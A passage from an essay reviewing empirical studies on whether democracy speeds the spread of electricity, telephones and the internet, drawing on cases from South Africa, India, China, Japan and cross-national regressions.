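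This difference-in-differences design compares places that the same change affected to different degrees. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in one municipality are new voters and its electrification rate rises from 70 to 75 per cent, while in another 90 per cent are new voters and the rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The second municipality has 50 points more new voters and gained 10 points more electrification, so each extra point of new voters goes with 0.2 points more electrification. Kroth and colleagues found that places with more new voters gained more, and concluded that extending the vote had increased electrification. Across the country, the share of households that used electric light rose from about 58 to about 70 per cent between the two censuses.

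Places with many new voters may have gained more connections because they had fewer to begin with. A suburb where 98 per cent of homes already have power can gain at most 2 percentage points. Kroth and colleagues controlled for local conditions and for influences that spread between neighbouring areas. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis in a setting where the new vote cannot have had any effect. An apparent effect there would mean that the method was picking up something else, perhaps a long-running trend in black areas. Their conclusion held up under these checks.

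However, the 1996 census came two years after the national election, so the baseline probably already includes some of the vote's effect, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the state power company Eskom had begun connecting black townships in the early 1990s, while white politicians still governed. Those politicians were already negotiating the end of their own rule, though, so the coming vote may have influenced them. The design also cannot fully separate the effect of the vote from that of the party that won it. The ANC believed in repairing what apartheid had done, and might have connected the same homes even if it had not feared losing the next election.

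Extending the vote brought more South African homes onto the grid, but which homes were connected first depended partly on local support for the ANC. Where municipalities lacked the staff and equipment to distribute electricity themselves, Eskom connected homes, and Kroth and colleagues found that it gave priority to the ANC's core areas. A government concerned only with need would have had no reason to do this. The theory of winning coalitions would predict such favouritism from a ruler with a small circle of supporters, but here an elected government with a very large one did it too. Kroth and colleagues conclude that democracy's effect on basic services depends on how far the national government can influence what happens locally.

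### China's connections and India's

South Africa best supports the claim, while the comparison between China and India most clearly contradicts it. China and India were both poor, rural and very large in the mid-twentieth century. India held competitive elections for almost all of the next fifty years and China held none, yet China connected its people to electricity much sooner.

Only 1,500 villages in India had electricity at independence in 1947, according to Burlig and Preonas (2024), *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*. By 2004 about 467,000 villages, nearly four in five, had some supply, but 57 per cent of rural households had no connection to the grid. In China, most villages had some supply by the end of the 1970s. According to official figures current at the time and cited in Min's 2008 draft on electrification, fewer than 2 per cent of people in China lacked electricity,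 compared with 57 per cent in India.

The Indian figure is probably too high. It matches the rate that Burlig and Preonas give for rural households alone, and Indian towns were far better supplied than villages. In the 2001 census, about 44 per cent of Indian households did not use electricity for lighting. That still puts autocratic China more than 40 percentage points ahead of India.

Min replies that governments supply these numbers, using inconsistent definitions and unreliable estimation methods, and that satellite data differ from them. Min's measure, the unlit population, is nearly the same in both countries.

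| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| People without electricity, official, early 2000s | under 2% | 57% |
| People living in unlit areas, 2003 | 25.9% | 23.1% |
| The same, in millions | 342 | 249 |

In presenting Min's later book, the University of Michigan repeated that a quarter of China's people lived in places that gave off no stable light, most of them in poorer provinces such as Sichuan, Yunnan and Guizhou.

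Autocracies do seem to overstate their GDP, as Martinez found, and an official who is expected to report that a province is connected has every reason to do so. But misreporting is not enough to explain the gap between India and China. Exaggeration by India's government would have lowered its figure, so the whole gap would have to come from false reporting in China, and the satellite data don't show enough unlit areas for that. If all 342 million Chinese in unlit areas had no electricity and everyone in lit areas had it, 26 per cent of Chinese would lack electricity, well above the official 2 per cent but still far below India's figure.

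For China and India to be level in homes as well as in places, a great many homes in China's lit villages would also have to be unconnected, as they were in India. Even if everyone in India's dark areas lacked electricity, the International Energy Agency's count implies that about 190 million people in its lit areas did too, or 23 per cent of the people there. If the same share of people in China's lit areas had been unconnected, some 570 million Chinese would have lacked electricity, whereas the official figure implied 26 million at most. Min offers no evidence that the official figure was wrong by that much.

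The satellite estimates may also be wrong for China. Min took their poor match with the official figures as evidence against those figures, but it could equally be evidence against the satellite method, which misses villages without street lamps. Sichuan, Yunnan and Guizhou probably had many such villages, because they are mountainous and have many small, scattered settlements. According to the 2008 draft, the yearly composite images may also show places with dim or irregular light as dark.

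Even if Min is right that the two countries were level in 2003, that is a poor result for the claim. India had been a democracy for nearly all of the period over which Min counts democratic years, so on Min's own estimates it should have been well ahead. The best defence of the claim is that China was by then richer per head, so a tie means that India had done somewhat better than its income would suggest. India is only one exception among the long-lived democracies, but about a billion people lived there.

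### How China extended its rural grid

Communities, more than the national government, paid for the first stage of rural electrification in China, and for most of the period the central government did not extend rural electricity by ordering lines to be built. Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, who study Indian electricity, briefly describe the Chinese case in *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (2020). In some places the utility hired local farmers part-time to collect the bills. Much of the early power came from small local dams, and in 1983 the central government chose 100 counties for a trial of electrification based on them.

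This gave villages a supply that was cheap to set up but often weak. The second stage began in 1998, when the central government paid to rebuild rural networks, put local operators under the control of larger utilities, and aimed to charge villagers the same prices as city dwellers. By then nearly every village already had power lines, and villagers were used to paying for electricity. Official figures show that losses stayed low even after the national grid took over, and Burgess and colleagues suggest that the early local involvement may be the reason.

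Little of what China did seems to have required an autocracy. The United States electrified its countryside largely through co-operatives of farmers, who maintained the lines and collected the bills. South Korea, which was mostly under authoritarian rule while its villages got power, also relied on local participation. The Chinese state did have advantages that are harder to copy, including the ability to demand labour from villagers and a party organisation that reached all of them. These are forms of state capacity, which India's government had less of. It is fair to credit China's success to state capacity and local finance rather than to the absence of elections, but by the same reasoning, the success of rich democracies may owe as little to the presence of elections.

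### Elections and the supply of power in India

India's elections did influence the supply of electricity. State governments own most power distribution companies and appoint their managers. States have rarely had enough electricity to satisfy everyone, so politicians' influence over who gets it has been valuable.

Comparing electricity supply in election and non-election years may mislead, because governments choose some election dates and voters may be using more power in those months anyway. *Election cycles and electricity provision* (Baskaran, Min and Uppal, 2015) avoids this problem by using by-elections that a state had to hold because a sitting member of its assembly had died. Such deaths do not follow the local economy, so if night-time light jumps in the constituency that year, the by-election is the likely cause.

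*Political distortions in the Indian electricity sector*, a summary for the International Growth Centre, describes Atrauli, a constituency in Uttar Pradesh. The share of its villages with visible light at night rose from 26 per cent in 2003 to 72 per cent in 2004, when it held a by-election, and fell to 24 per cent in 2005. Atrauli, the former seat of a man who had twice led the state government, is an extreme case, but the same pattern appeared on average across about 4,000 constituencies. The rise was larger in closely fought seats, in seats that the governing party had held, and in states where the government had only a narrow majority, all places where a politician who wanted to win would send extra electricity.

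States did not generate more electricity in by-election years, and Baskaran and colleagues found that constituencies without by-elections received less. Atrauli's voters therefore gained at the expense of voters elsewhere. The study also found no gain in the output of the surrounding district. Regular state elections, in which every seat is contested at once, may be less zero-sum. According to the University of Michigan, Min found that more villages in Uttar Pradesh had a stable supply in state election years than in other years. Even so, a supply that improves when votes are due and worsens afterwards is a weak form of the accountability that the claim relies on.

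Politicians can also help voters by letting them use electricity without paying for it. Min and Golden (2014), in *Electoral cycles in electricity losses in India*, studied the power that utilities send out but never bill for, which came to about a third of the country's supply. Using four decades of records from Uttar Pradesh, they found that these losses tended to rise just before state elections. Where losses grew, the party holding the seat was more likely to keep it. They read this as parties deliberately directing power to people who pay a flat rate or nothing. The timing supports their reading, since technical faults would not follow an electoral calendar. The link with re-election is only a correlation, because a party may be most generous in seats it would have won anyway.

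The most detailed evidence comes from West Bengal, a state where one public company supplies about 72 million people. *The Price of Power* (Mahadevan 2024) uses the company's billing records and satellite images to compare constituencies that the state's new ruling party narrowly won in 2011 with those it narrowly lost. These constituencies should be alike in everything except who represents them. After the election, the ones the party had won gave off more light at night, so they were using more power, yet their billed consumption was almost 40 per cent lower.

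Someone had altered the bills. In the winning party's seats, an unusual number of accounts showed consumption in exact multiples of ten, as if a clerk had made the numbers up. The first digits of the bills also departed further from Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in naturally occurring numbers and which auditors use to detect fraud. Each constituency has only a handful of billing offices, and Mahadevan thinks local politicians pressured them. Regular audits had missed the changes. The company lost more than $3.5 billion and the favoured customers gained $2.7 billion. The difference of about $0.9 billion was wasted, because people used power that was worth less to them than it cost to supply.

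The bills alone would wrongly suggest that politicians were sending power to areas that had voted against them, and the satellite images alone that connected areas simply had better access. Mahadevan found the same excess of light in other Indian states in elections between 2009 and 2022, but had no bills to compare it with.

These findings don't show that autocrats distribute electricity more fairly. Min's 2008 draft mentions Gbadolite, the remote home town that Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, embellished with public money. In India the favoured group is larger and changes when the government does, which is some improvement. But the studies agree that competition for votes in India largely affected who got scarce electricity, and did much less to increase the supply.

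### Electricity as a right

Burgess and colleagues argue that electricity stayed scarce because of a belief most people would find attractive, that everyone deserves it whether or not they can pay. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has listed electricity with food and shelter among the necessities of a dignified life. If voters and officials share that belief, they tolerate low prices, unpaid bills and illegal connections, and the distribution company loses money on each unit it sells. Subsidies cover part of the loss, but when the money runs out, the company, which is not allowed to close, can only limit its losses by selling less. It does this by switching off the supply for part of the day. Because the cuts affect those who pay and those who don't alike, customers have even less reason to pay, and the cycle continues.

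Bihar, a poor state of about 100 million people, supplies the numbers. In 2018 its utility bought power at 6.8 US cents a kilowatt-hour and charged households about 3.8 cents. Some 10 per cent of the power disappeared in the wires for technical reasons, customers with illegal connections took a further 20 per cent, and about 15 per cent of what the utility did bill went unpaid. What it collected for each unit it had bought was therefore

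3.8 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 2.3 cents

or about a third of the cost. Even if the state government had paid every subsidy in full and on time, the utility would have been a cent short on every unit, before spending anything on poles and wires.

In a sample of 172 local lines serving villages and small towns in Bihar, customers received about 17 hours of power a day on average, and nobody had a full 24. Areas that paid their whole bill received slightly less power than areas that paid nothing. India had enough power stations to supply more, since its coal plants ran at under 70 per cent of capacity in 2012 and 55 per cent in 2018, so a utility with money could have bought more power.

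The belief that electricity is a right also protects better-off households. Households that used over 100 kilowatt-hours a month, a small and comparatively well-off minority, owed more than half of the money lost to unpaid bills in rural and small-town Bihar. Poor households spent about three times as much on mobile phones as on electricity, which suggests that many could have paid something. Burgess and colleagues surveyed about 7,000 households, and 78 per cent thought that someone with an illegal connection was unlikely to be penalised.

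Burgess and colleagues do not compare regimes, so they cannot show how much of this is due to democracy, and their international figures point to poverty as well. Low-income countries lose or fail to bill about 23 per cent of their power, against 6 per cent in high-income ones. Losses are highest where about 40 per cent of people have access, as the grid expands into the countryside. Pakistan and Nigeria have had similar troubles under both elected and military governments. But elections do seem to make the cycle hard to escape. Delhi privatised its electricity distribution in 2002 and cut its losses very quickly. In 2015 an elected city government halved the price of power for households using under 400 kilowatt-hours a month, which was more than 80 per cent of them, and in 2019 it made the first 200 free. This is roughly what median-voter theory would predict, since the benefit is wide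 enough to include the middle of the electorate, and a party that proposed to withdraw it would have a hard campaign.

India's central government bailed out the state utilities in 2002, 2011 and 2016–17, the last time at a cost of $42 billion. A utility that expects another rescue has little reason to offend voters by collecting its debts. Burgess and colleagues were trying a remedy in Bihar that publicly tied each area's hours of supply to the share of its bills that people paid. But customers who pay still lose power if their neighbours don't pay.

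### What a connection changed

So far this section has covered who gets electricity and for how many hours. India's national rural electrification programme allowed Burlig and Preonas to study, on an unusually large scale, whether it makes people better off. The programme began in 2005, covered more than 400,000 villages and by 2011 had connected 17.5 million households, about a fifth of the rural households that had lacked power.

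In the first wave of districts, a village qualified only if it contained a neighbourhood of at least 300 people. Burlig and Preonas compared villages just above this cutoff with villages just below it. These villages were hardly different, so any difference in how they fared afterwards should be due to the programme. Officials could not have adjusted the populations to make villages qualify, because the figures came from a census taken four years before the programme was announced. Burlig and Preonas also compared districts funded between 2005 and 2008 with those funded between 2008 and 2011, which let them study villages of every size.

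The programme connected about one in seven previously unconnected households in the first-wave districts, and average household use rose by 4 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run two 15-watt bulbs for about four and a half hours a night. But spending per person, the study's preferred measure of living standards, hardly changed over the next three to five years. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 2 per cent among villages near the 300-person line, and of more than 8 per cent across the wider comparison of districts.

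These effects are modest partly because most villages received only some new connections. Burlig and Preonas therefore estimated what full electrification would be worth over twenty years, after costs, and found that it depended heavily on the size of the village.

| Population of village | Yearly return on full electrification |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 33% |

A public project usually needs to return 10 to 12 per cent to be worth its cost. Returns in the smallest villages are well below that, and returns in the largest are well above it. A power line costs less per person when it serves more people, and Burlig and Preonas saw signs that firms were growing only in the larger villages.

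Supporters of universal access have two good explanations for the disappointing incomes. Three to five years may be too short a time for a village to build businesses around electricity. The supply was also poor. The average electrified village in the study's setting received under 11 hours of commercial power a day, and a mill or a cold store needs more than that. If so, the rationing that Burgess and colleagues describe partly explains the disappointing incomes, and a connection with a full day's supply might have done much more. Burlig and Preonas cannot test this, because the programme did not deliver such a supply. The difficulty does not seem confined to villages. Lemanski, Haque and de Groot (2025) argue in *The false optimism of electrification* that universal access in South Africa has not delivered an energy transformation in the cities.

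The difference between access and benefit matters for the claim about democracy because politicians earn credit mainly for access. Voters can see when a village of 300 is connected to the grid. It is harder to credit any one politician for a reliable supply ten years later, and voters would blame a government that raised prices to pay for it. Elections may therefore push a government to connect the smallest villages, where the economic gains are smallest. This is admirable if access is a matter of dignity, but wasteful if the aim is to raise incomes.

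### India today

India has since closed most of the gap in connections. According to the International Energy Agency, it accounted for over 80 per cent of the world's new household grid connections between 2000 and 2016. In April 2018 the government announced that every village had power, and a further programme waived connection charges for poor households. The India Residential Energy Survey of 2020, a household survey by the Delhi research institute CEEW, found that about 97 per cent of households had electricity. On the official figures, China reached that level in the 1990s, about a quarter of a century before democratic India.

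Reliability has also improved, from a low base. In 2012 the median rural household in India had under 10 hours of power a day, and the median urban household had over 19. In the 2020 survey, households reported an average of about 20.6 hours. The Ministry of Power puts the rural average at 12.5 hours in 2014 and about 22 in 2024. The ministry's figures come from the utilities that supply the power, so they deserve some of the suspicion that Min directed at China's figures.

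## Telephones and the power of existing industries

Indian politicians could steer scarce electricity towards the voters they needed because state companies controlled the wires. In most countries a state monopoly also ran the fixed telephone network. It owned the cables and exchanges, set the price and decided which streets to connect. Mobile phones spread later, mostly through competing firms. One mast serves everybody within range, so a mobile company needs much less fixed investment in each place than one that has to run a wire to every house.

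Regime type should therefore matter much more for fixed lines than for mobile phones. Baum and Lake's theory, in which the state is a monopolist that profits by restricting supply, describes a state telephone company almost literally. Suppose a line costs 100 a year to provide, and three households would pay 250, 200 and 120 for one. The company earns most by charging 200, which sells two lines for a profit of 200. At 120 all three households would have a telephone, but the profit would be only 60. An elected government has a reason to order the lower price, because all three households vote. Competing firms, however, would undercut one another until the price was close to 100, and all three households would have a telephone even without elections. If so, the number of firms that a government licenses should matter more than how it came to power.

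A state monopoly can also fail by charging too little, as India's electricity companies did under elected governments. A telephone company that did the same would ration lines by making people wait for them.

### Elections and open markets

Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal (2014), in *Trade Liberalization, Democratization and Technology Adoption*, examined whether democracy and open markets promote technology adoption on their own or only together. Their data cover 83 technologies, including communications, in 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. They counted a country as a democracy if its Polity score was above zero, a lower threshold than the usual 6. In a simple comparison, democracies used more than four times as much of the average technology as autocracies. With country fixed effects, this lead disappeared, and countries that democratised did slightly worse than those that did not, though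 the difference was not statistically significant.

When Cervellati and colleagues took trade into account, they found that the effect of democratisation depended on whether the economy was open. They treated an economy as closed if it had very high tariffs or other import barriers, a large black market in its currency, a socialist system or a state monopoly on major exports. Democratisation lowered adoption by about 12 per cent in a closed economy and raised it by about 7 per cent in an open one. Opening to trade lowered adoption by about 17 per cent in an autocracy and raised it by about 2 per cent in a democracy.

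Their explanation is that the elite in an autocracy lives off an old sector, such as land or mining, and wants cheap labour there. In a closed economy, better technology in industry makes manufactured goods cheaper and pushes workers back into the old sector, so the elite gains. In an open economy, industry can sell abroad, so better technology draws workers away from the old sector and raises wages there. This gives the elite a reason to block the technology, and it has the power to do so until the country democratises.

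Open markets under autocracy were associated with less new technology, which counts against the simple view that competition makes regime type irrelevant. But it is doubtful that opening markets and democratising together brought a gain. Added together, the estimates imply that a closed autocracy that did both ended up about 11 per cent below where it would otherwise have been, and Cervellati and colleagues call the total effect ambiguous. The version of their paper published in 2018 still finds that the two changes reinforce each other.

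The evidence on telephones is indirect because the main estimates pool communications with farming, steel, health and other sectors. When Cervellati and colleagues left out communications, transport and finance, the general pattern held, so telephones do not drive it. Openness to trade is a rough measure of competition between telephone companies, because a country can have both low tariffs and a single state-owned network. The data end in 2000, before mobile phones had reached most people in poor countries.

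### Why an incumbent pays for a barrier

The elite in that account blocks technology to protect its hold on labour. An existing industry may block a new technology simply to keep its customers. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, followed 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries to test whether industries do this, and whether they do it less in democracies.

Their model has three periods. In the first, only the old technology exists, and its producer can offer the legislature money to regulate the new one heavily when it appears. In the second, the new technology arrives. By the third, it has become so cheap that it wins despite the regulation. Lobbying therefore buys only a delay, and the incumbent will pay no more than the profit it makes during that delay. The legislature accepts a payment C if

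C ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

Here b is the value to legislators of a period in office, and β is roughly their chance of staying in office after they pass the regulation. The 2 stands for the two periods still to come. S is the cost of getting round the courts and other institutions. In an autocracy β is 1, since voters cannot punish anyone, so only the S term remains.

Suppose b is 10, S is 3 and the delay is worth 7 to the incumbent firm. In an autocracy, the legislature's price for the regulation is 3, so the firm pays and the new technology comes late. In a democracy where the regulation would cut the chance of staying in office to 0.6, the price is 8 + 3 = 11. That is more than the delay is worth to the firm, so it doesn't pay and the new technology arrives on time.

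Lobbying by an existing industry makes no difference if the new technology is far better than the old one. If regulation doubles the cost of a machine that does a hundred times the work, buyers will choose it anyway. Political institutions should therefore matter more where a new technology is only a modest improvement.

Comin and Hobijn argued in the first version of their paper, in 2005, that real dictators have to buy the support of an elite by giving away some of their power. They were answering the objection that a dictator in full control of the economy would want the best technology and would ignore the lobby. Their argument is close to the idea of a small winning coalition. Their historical examples show that incumbents also lobby elected governments. British road builders, for instance, gave £714,000 to the governing Conservatives in 1991, when roads received 93 per cent of spending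 on transport infrastructure and rail received 4 per cent.

### Which technologies have a close predecessor

The test depends on sorting the 20 technologies correctly. Comin and Hobijn compared each one with what it replaced, using its performance within about thirty years of its invention. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes, so they treated it as having no close predecessor. They put newspapers, personal computers, industrial robots and passenger railways in the same group.

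They put the telephone in the other group. Reading out a message by telephone was about six times as fast as tapping it in Morse code and decoding it. But dispatching trains and sending news to ten cities each took about as long by either method. The average gain over the three tasks was a little under threefold. They also put mobile phones in this group, because users in a 1993 Gallup survey said they were 34 per cent more productive than with a fixed phone.

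Both judgements are open to question. Unlike the telegraph, the telephone let people talk from home without a trained operator tapping out their words. The Gallup figure describes people who could have used a fixed phone, but a family in a village without wires has no such choice. For freight railways, Comin and Hobijn counted canals as a close predecessor only in countries that had them. If they had treated landlines the same way, mobile phones would have had a close predecessor in France but hardly any in a country with few landlines. The theory then implies that regime type should matter less for mobile phones in the poorest countries. The exception would be a country where the state telephone company has few customers but enough influence over the ministry to keep rivals from getting a licence.

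Comin and Hobijn also made a narrower classification, which required the old technology to have high fixed costs as well. Few firms can enter such an industry, and those that do have large profits to defend. Telephones and mobile phones still qualify because telegraph and telephone networks were expensive to build, but radio drops out because its predecessor, the newspaper, was cheap to start.

### Telephones in Japan and France

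Comin and Hobijn illustrate the argument with Japan, which the military effectively governed from 1932 to 1945, and democratic France. France was richer, so the comparison does not hold income equal, but Japan had caught up with it in telephones per head by the early 1930s. The gap reopened under the military government and did not close until 1960. The state ran the telephone service in both countries, so state ownership alone cannot explain this. French people sent fewer and fewer telegrams after 1920 as they switched to telephones, while telegrams per head in Japan did not fall during the 1930s.

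Comin and Hobijn attribute this to lobbying. Japanese equipment makers at first merged with subsidiaries of foreign firms to get better technology. NEC, for example, joined with the overseas arm of the American company Western Electric. Once the Japanese firms had nearly caught up, they lobbied for limits on foreign ownership and a ban on foreign investment, and improvements in telephones stopped. The restrictions did not hold back telegraphs, because Japanese firms had already mastered them.

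The example fits the theory only loosely. The lobbyists were domestic firms shutting out foreign competitors, and some of them made telephones themselves, so this was not a case of telegraph companies blocking the telephone. Japan was also at war from 1937, and bombing destroyed much of its network, which would have delayed telephones under any government.

Some of the supporting evidence also predates military rule. A civilian cabinet that answered to an elected parliament was in office when the railway ministry planned in 1930 to protect its trains from buses and lorries, and when the government let established cotton spinners restrict output under its Major Industries Control Law in December 1931. The military period brought harsher measures. In 1934 the government forced cement companies with modern machinery to obey a cartel they had left, and from late 1935 newly installed spindles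 faced tighter limits on output than old ones.

### The test and its results

Individual cases like these cannot show how much institutions matter on average, so Comin and Hobijn turned to a regression:

1. They measured the adoption of each technology in each country, averaged over five-year periods. For telephones this was the logarithm of the number per head. They stopped following a technology once it had matured or begun to decline.
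2. They scored four political institutions: how democratic the regime was, from 0 to 10 on a scale drawn from Polity; whether the military controlled it; how independent the legislature was, from 0 (none exists) to 3; and how effective the courts were, from 0 to 10.
3. They removed the average level of each technology in each period, and controlled for income per head, school enrolment and electricity production.
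4. They estimated two effects for each institution, a general one for all technologies and an extra one for technologies with a close predecessor.

Democracies may differ from autocracies in many ways that help or hinder all new technologies, such as having honest officials or good ports, but these differences should show up in the general effect. The extra effect should capture only what matters more when an incumbent exists. Comin and Hobijn expected democracy and good courts to have a positive extra effect because they make it more expensive for incumbents to obtain barriers. They expected military rule and an independent legislature to have a negative one. A legislature that answers to nobody else can pass a barrier more easily, so it is cheaper to lobby.

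All four predictions held. The table gives the estimates from the 2006 version of the study, and its last column is the sum of the first two. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.

| Institution | General effect | Extra effect with a close predecessor | Total with a close predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point | −0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Military regime | +0.29* | −1.00 | −0.71 |
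| Independent legislature, per point | +0.14* | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Effective courts, per point | +0.04* | +0.07 | +0.11 |

For the 14 technologies that Comin and Hobijn measured in logarithms, a difference of 0.1 means about 10 per cent. On these averages, if two countries were alike except that one scored five points higher on democracy, the more democratic country would have about 42 per cent fewer telegrams per head and about 10 per cent more telephones. It would therefore have nearly twice as many telephones for every telegram, and the test detects this ratio.

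These results support the theory of lobbying, but not the claim that democracies spread technology faster. Democracy was associated with slower adoption of technologies that had no close predecessor, and made almost no difference to the rest. When Comin and Hobijn left out the extra effects and looked at all 20 technologies together, democracy had no reliable link with adoption. They do not explain the slower adoption, because their test relies only on the difference between the two groups of technologies. Perhaps unelected governments drove the adoption of some of these technologies themselves. By 1885, before Japan had an elected parliament, its government had built over 60 per cent of the country's railways.

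The result for legislatures also favours some autocracies. A full democracy with a fully independent legislature would have about 30 per cent fewer telephones than an otherwise similar civilian autocracy without one, which gets the lowest score on the legislature scale. Courts rated three points better would roughly cancel this difference, and democracies often do have better courts. But the court ratings date from 1980 to 1983, and Comin and Hobijn applied them to the whole two centuries, so they are a poor guide to how well judges policed bribery when the telephone was new.

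The findings about democracy and military rule are also less robust than the one about legislatures. Comin and Hobijn re-ran the test with each country's institutions from five years earlier, which reduces the risk that the results reflect technology's effect on politics, and the extra effects held up or grew. When they added country fixed effects, separately for each group of technologies, the extra effect of democracy shrank from 0.13 to 0.05 and that of military rule from −1.19 to −0.49, and neither remained statistically significant. With the narrower group, whose predecessors had high fixed costs, both just missed the usual threshold for significance. The effect of an independent legislature hardly changed. When they allowed for errors that persist from one period to the next, the extra effect of democracy fell by almost half and that of the legislature by about two thirds, declines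 that Comin and Hobijn call small.

They estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in the adoption of technologies with a close predecessor. This seems too high. Once the average for each technology and period is removed, their whole regression, including income and schooling, explains only about 24 per cent of the variation in adoption. Adding the extra effects raised that figure by one point. Their estimate is probably too high because it counts only the extra effects, which the general effects of the same institutions partly cancel.

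### A sample of rich countries

The 23 countries are today's leading industrial economies, but not all of them have always been democracies. Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and Portugal all had long spells of autocracy, and the data start in 1788, when hardly any country had a broad franchise. The sample can therefore show how institutions were related to the adoption of technology while these countries were industrialising.

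The sample contains no country that stayed poor or is an autocracy now. All its autocracies later became rich democracies, which probably makes autocracy look better than it would in a wider sample. But the sample also leaves out successful autocracies that never democratised, such as Singapore, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Military regimes make up only about 2 per cent of the observations, so the large estimate for military rule depends on a few episodes like Japan's.

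The mobile phone data allow comparisons only between democracies, because all 23 countries in the sample were holding competitive elections by the time people began buying mobile phones in the 1980s. Comin and Hobijn's findings about regime type come from older technologies, such as the telegraph, the railway and the fixed telephone, which spread when some of the countries had elected governments and others did not.

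## The internet

The internet spread while dozens of countries were autocracies, and international agencies have yearly estimates of its use for nearly every country. That makes it a better test of whether regime type affects the spread of technology than the telephone, which Comin and Hobijn could follow only in countries that are now rich democracies. An old industry may resist a new technology to protect its profits, but the internet worried rulers themselves, because it could bring in foreign news and help their opponents organise.

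The idea of the winning coalition explains why elected governments might provide more. *The Digital Divide* (Milner 2006) offers a theory of why unelected governments might obstruct a technology. Milner argues that a government must both want to slow a technology and be able to, and that autocrats are more likely to meet both conditions.

### Motive and means

Autocrats have reason to restrict the internet, because it gives citizens uncensored information, lets them share it at almost no cost and makes it easier to gather a crowd. They also have reason to welcome it, since a growing economy helps to keep them in power, and Milner describes China's leaders as torn between these motives. Elected leaders have less to fear from a well-informed public and a stronger economic reason to welcome the internet, because voters punish them for a bad economy.

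Milner lists eight ways governments had held the internet back. In the late 1990s Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen sent all foreign traffic through a few gateways that they could monitor. China made service providers sign a pledge of self-discipline and reportedly employed 30,000 police to watch messages. Cuba gave access only to a few public institutions. Jordan taxed the service heavily and told its telephone monopoly to keep charges high. Fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000. A democracy could copy Jordan's method, but most of the other methods would bring it into conflict with voters, courts or parliament. When some conservative members of Turkey's parliament proposed a closed national network, the public did not support it and the government refused.

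Censorship can slow internet adoption even when the government forces no one offline. Suppose 1,000 people would use an open internet, and surveillance frightens off 200 of them. The other 800 now have fewer people to write to and fewer sites to read, so some will decide a subscription isn't worth the price. Companies that expect this will build less of the network. Investors will still worry if an autocrat sincerely promises to leave the internet alone, because they know that nothing prevents the autocrat from changing course.

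### The gap in 2000

The raw figures fit the theory. In 2000, an average of 12 per cent of people were online in democracies, defined by the usual Polity cut-off of 6, compared with 2 per cent in autocracies. Democracies had 211 internet hosts (computers with their own address on the network) per 10,000 people, and autocracies had 10. But democracies were also richer, and the gap changes when Milner groups countries by income.

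| Income group, 2000 | Share online, democracies | Share online, autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 6% | 2% |
| High | nearly 30% | 17% |

Across all countries, the share of people online was six times as high in democracies as in autocracies. Within income groups, it was between 1.7 and 3 times as high. Incomes in the middle group range from under $1,000 a head to over $9,000, so income differences probably also explain part of its threefold gap. Rich democracies had about sixty times as many users per head as poor ones. Rich democracies also differed widely from one another, with nearly 60 per cent of people online in Iceland and only 14 per cent in France and Spain.

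Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that wealth was the main explanation. Pippa Norris, whose 2001 book Milner reviews, found that democracy predicted the share of people online in 2000, but the effect became insignificant once she controlled for economic and social conditions. Chinn and Fairlie (2010) linked computer or internet use around the same time to characteristics including income, schooling, city living, telephone lines, electricity consumption and the quality of regulation. Most early users dialled in over a telephone line and paid for the call as well as the subscription, so a household without a telephone could not easily get online.

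Governments influence several items on that list, however, including regulation and schooling, so holding them constant may hide part of what democracy did.

### Milner's estimate

Milner's main test follows 139 countries with Polity scores from 1991 to 2001 and relates the number of internet users per 10,000 people to the previous year's Polity score. All versions control for income per head, population and the urban share of the population. Some also control for telephone lines, the privatisation of telecommunications, war, the average number of users elsewhere or the American share of the world's users.

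More democratic countries gained users faster in every version. One extra Polity point multiplied the expected number of users by about 1.03, and these small steps compound. For a country that moved from -7 to +8, the multiplier is

e^(0.032 × 15) ≈ 1.6

so a country that would have had 2 per cent of its people online as an autocracy would have had about 3.2 per cent as a democracy. That is a substantial gain, but far less than the sixfold gap in the raw figures. Another way to judge its size is by time. In a version with a yearly trend, user numbers grew by nearly 60 per cent a year everywhere, and the same 15-point move was worth about fifteen months of that growth.

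The effect on hosts was about the same size. The host counts came from a survey that queried computers directly, so a government could not inflate them as it might inflate its number of users. The democratic advantage also remained when Milner controlled for telephone lines, which counts against the idea that democracies were ahead only because they had more of them.

The regressions do not test Milner's explanation for the advantage, though, because they include no measure of censorship or of the price of access. They can show that the number of users grew faster under more democratic governments, but not that autocrats' obstruction was the reason. Privatising the telephone company was associated with slightly fewer users, even though it ought to have lowered prices. Milner calls this odd, but selling a monopoly whole does not create the competition that would lower prices.

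The regressions also give an implausibly small effect for income. Doubling a country's income raises its number of users by only about 11 per cent, yet rich democracies had sixty times the users of poor ones. The effect is small because the method relies mainly on changes within countries, and few countries' incomes changed much in ten years. The method therefore cannot show that politics mattered more than wealth. Statisticians have also shown that Milner's type of model, a negative binomial regression with fixed effects, does not completely remove permanent differences between countries, so the estimate may still partly reflect the comparison between rich democracies and poor autocracies.

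### A lead that faded

A single estimate for a whole decade cannot show whether democracies' lead was growing or shrinking, so Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, ran a separate regression for each year from 1996 to 2013. Democracies were ahead in the early years, but autocracies caught up, and by 2013 the estimated difference was no longer statistically significant. By then, monarchies had overtaken democracies.

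Stier's explanation is that democracies adopt new technologies sooner, but autocrats follow once the economic gains outweigh the political risk. Those gains did grow, and Stier's book *Internet und Regimetyp* cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the internet economy of the G20 countries would double between 2010 and 2016, to four trillion dollars.

Milner's data end in 2001, within the period when Stier also finds that democracies led, so the two studies do not contradict each other on the early years. But Milner mainly asks whether a country gains users faster after it becomes more democratic, while Stier asks whether democracies have more users than autocracies at a given moment. A country that democratised in 2005 might have gained users faster as a result and still have trailed a rich monarchy in 2013.

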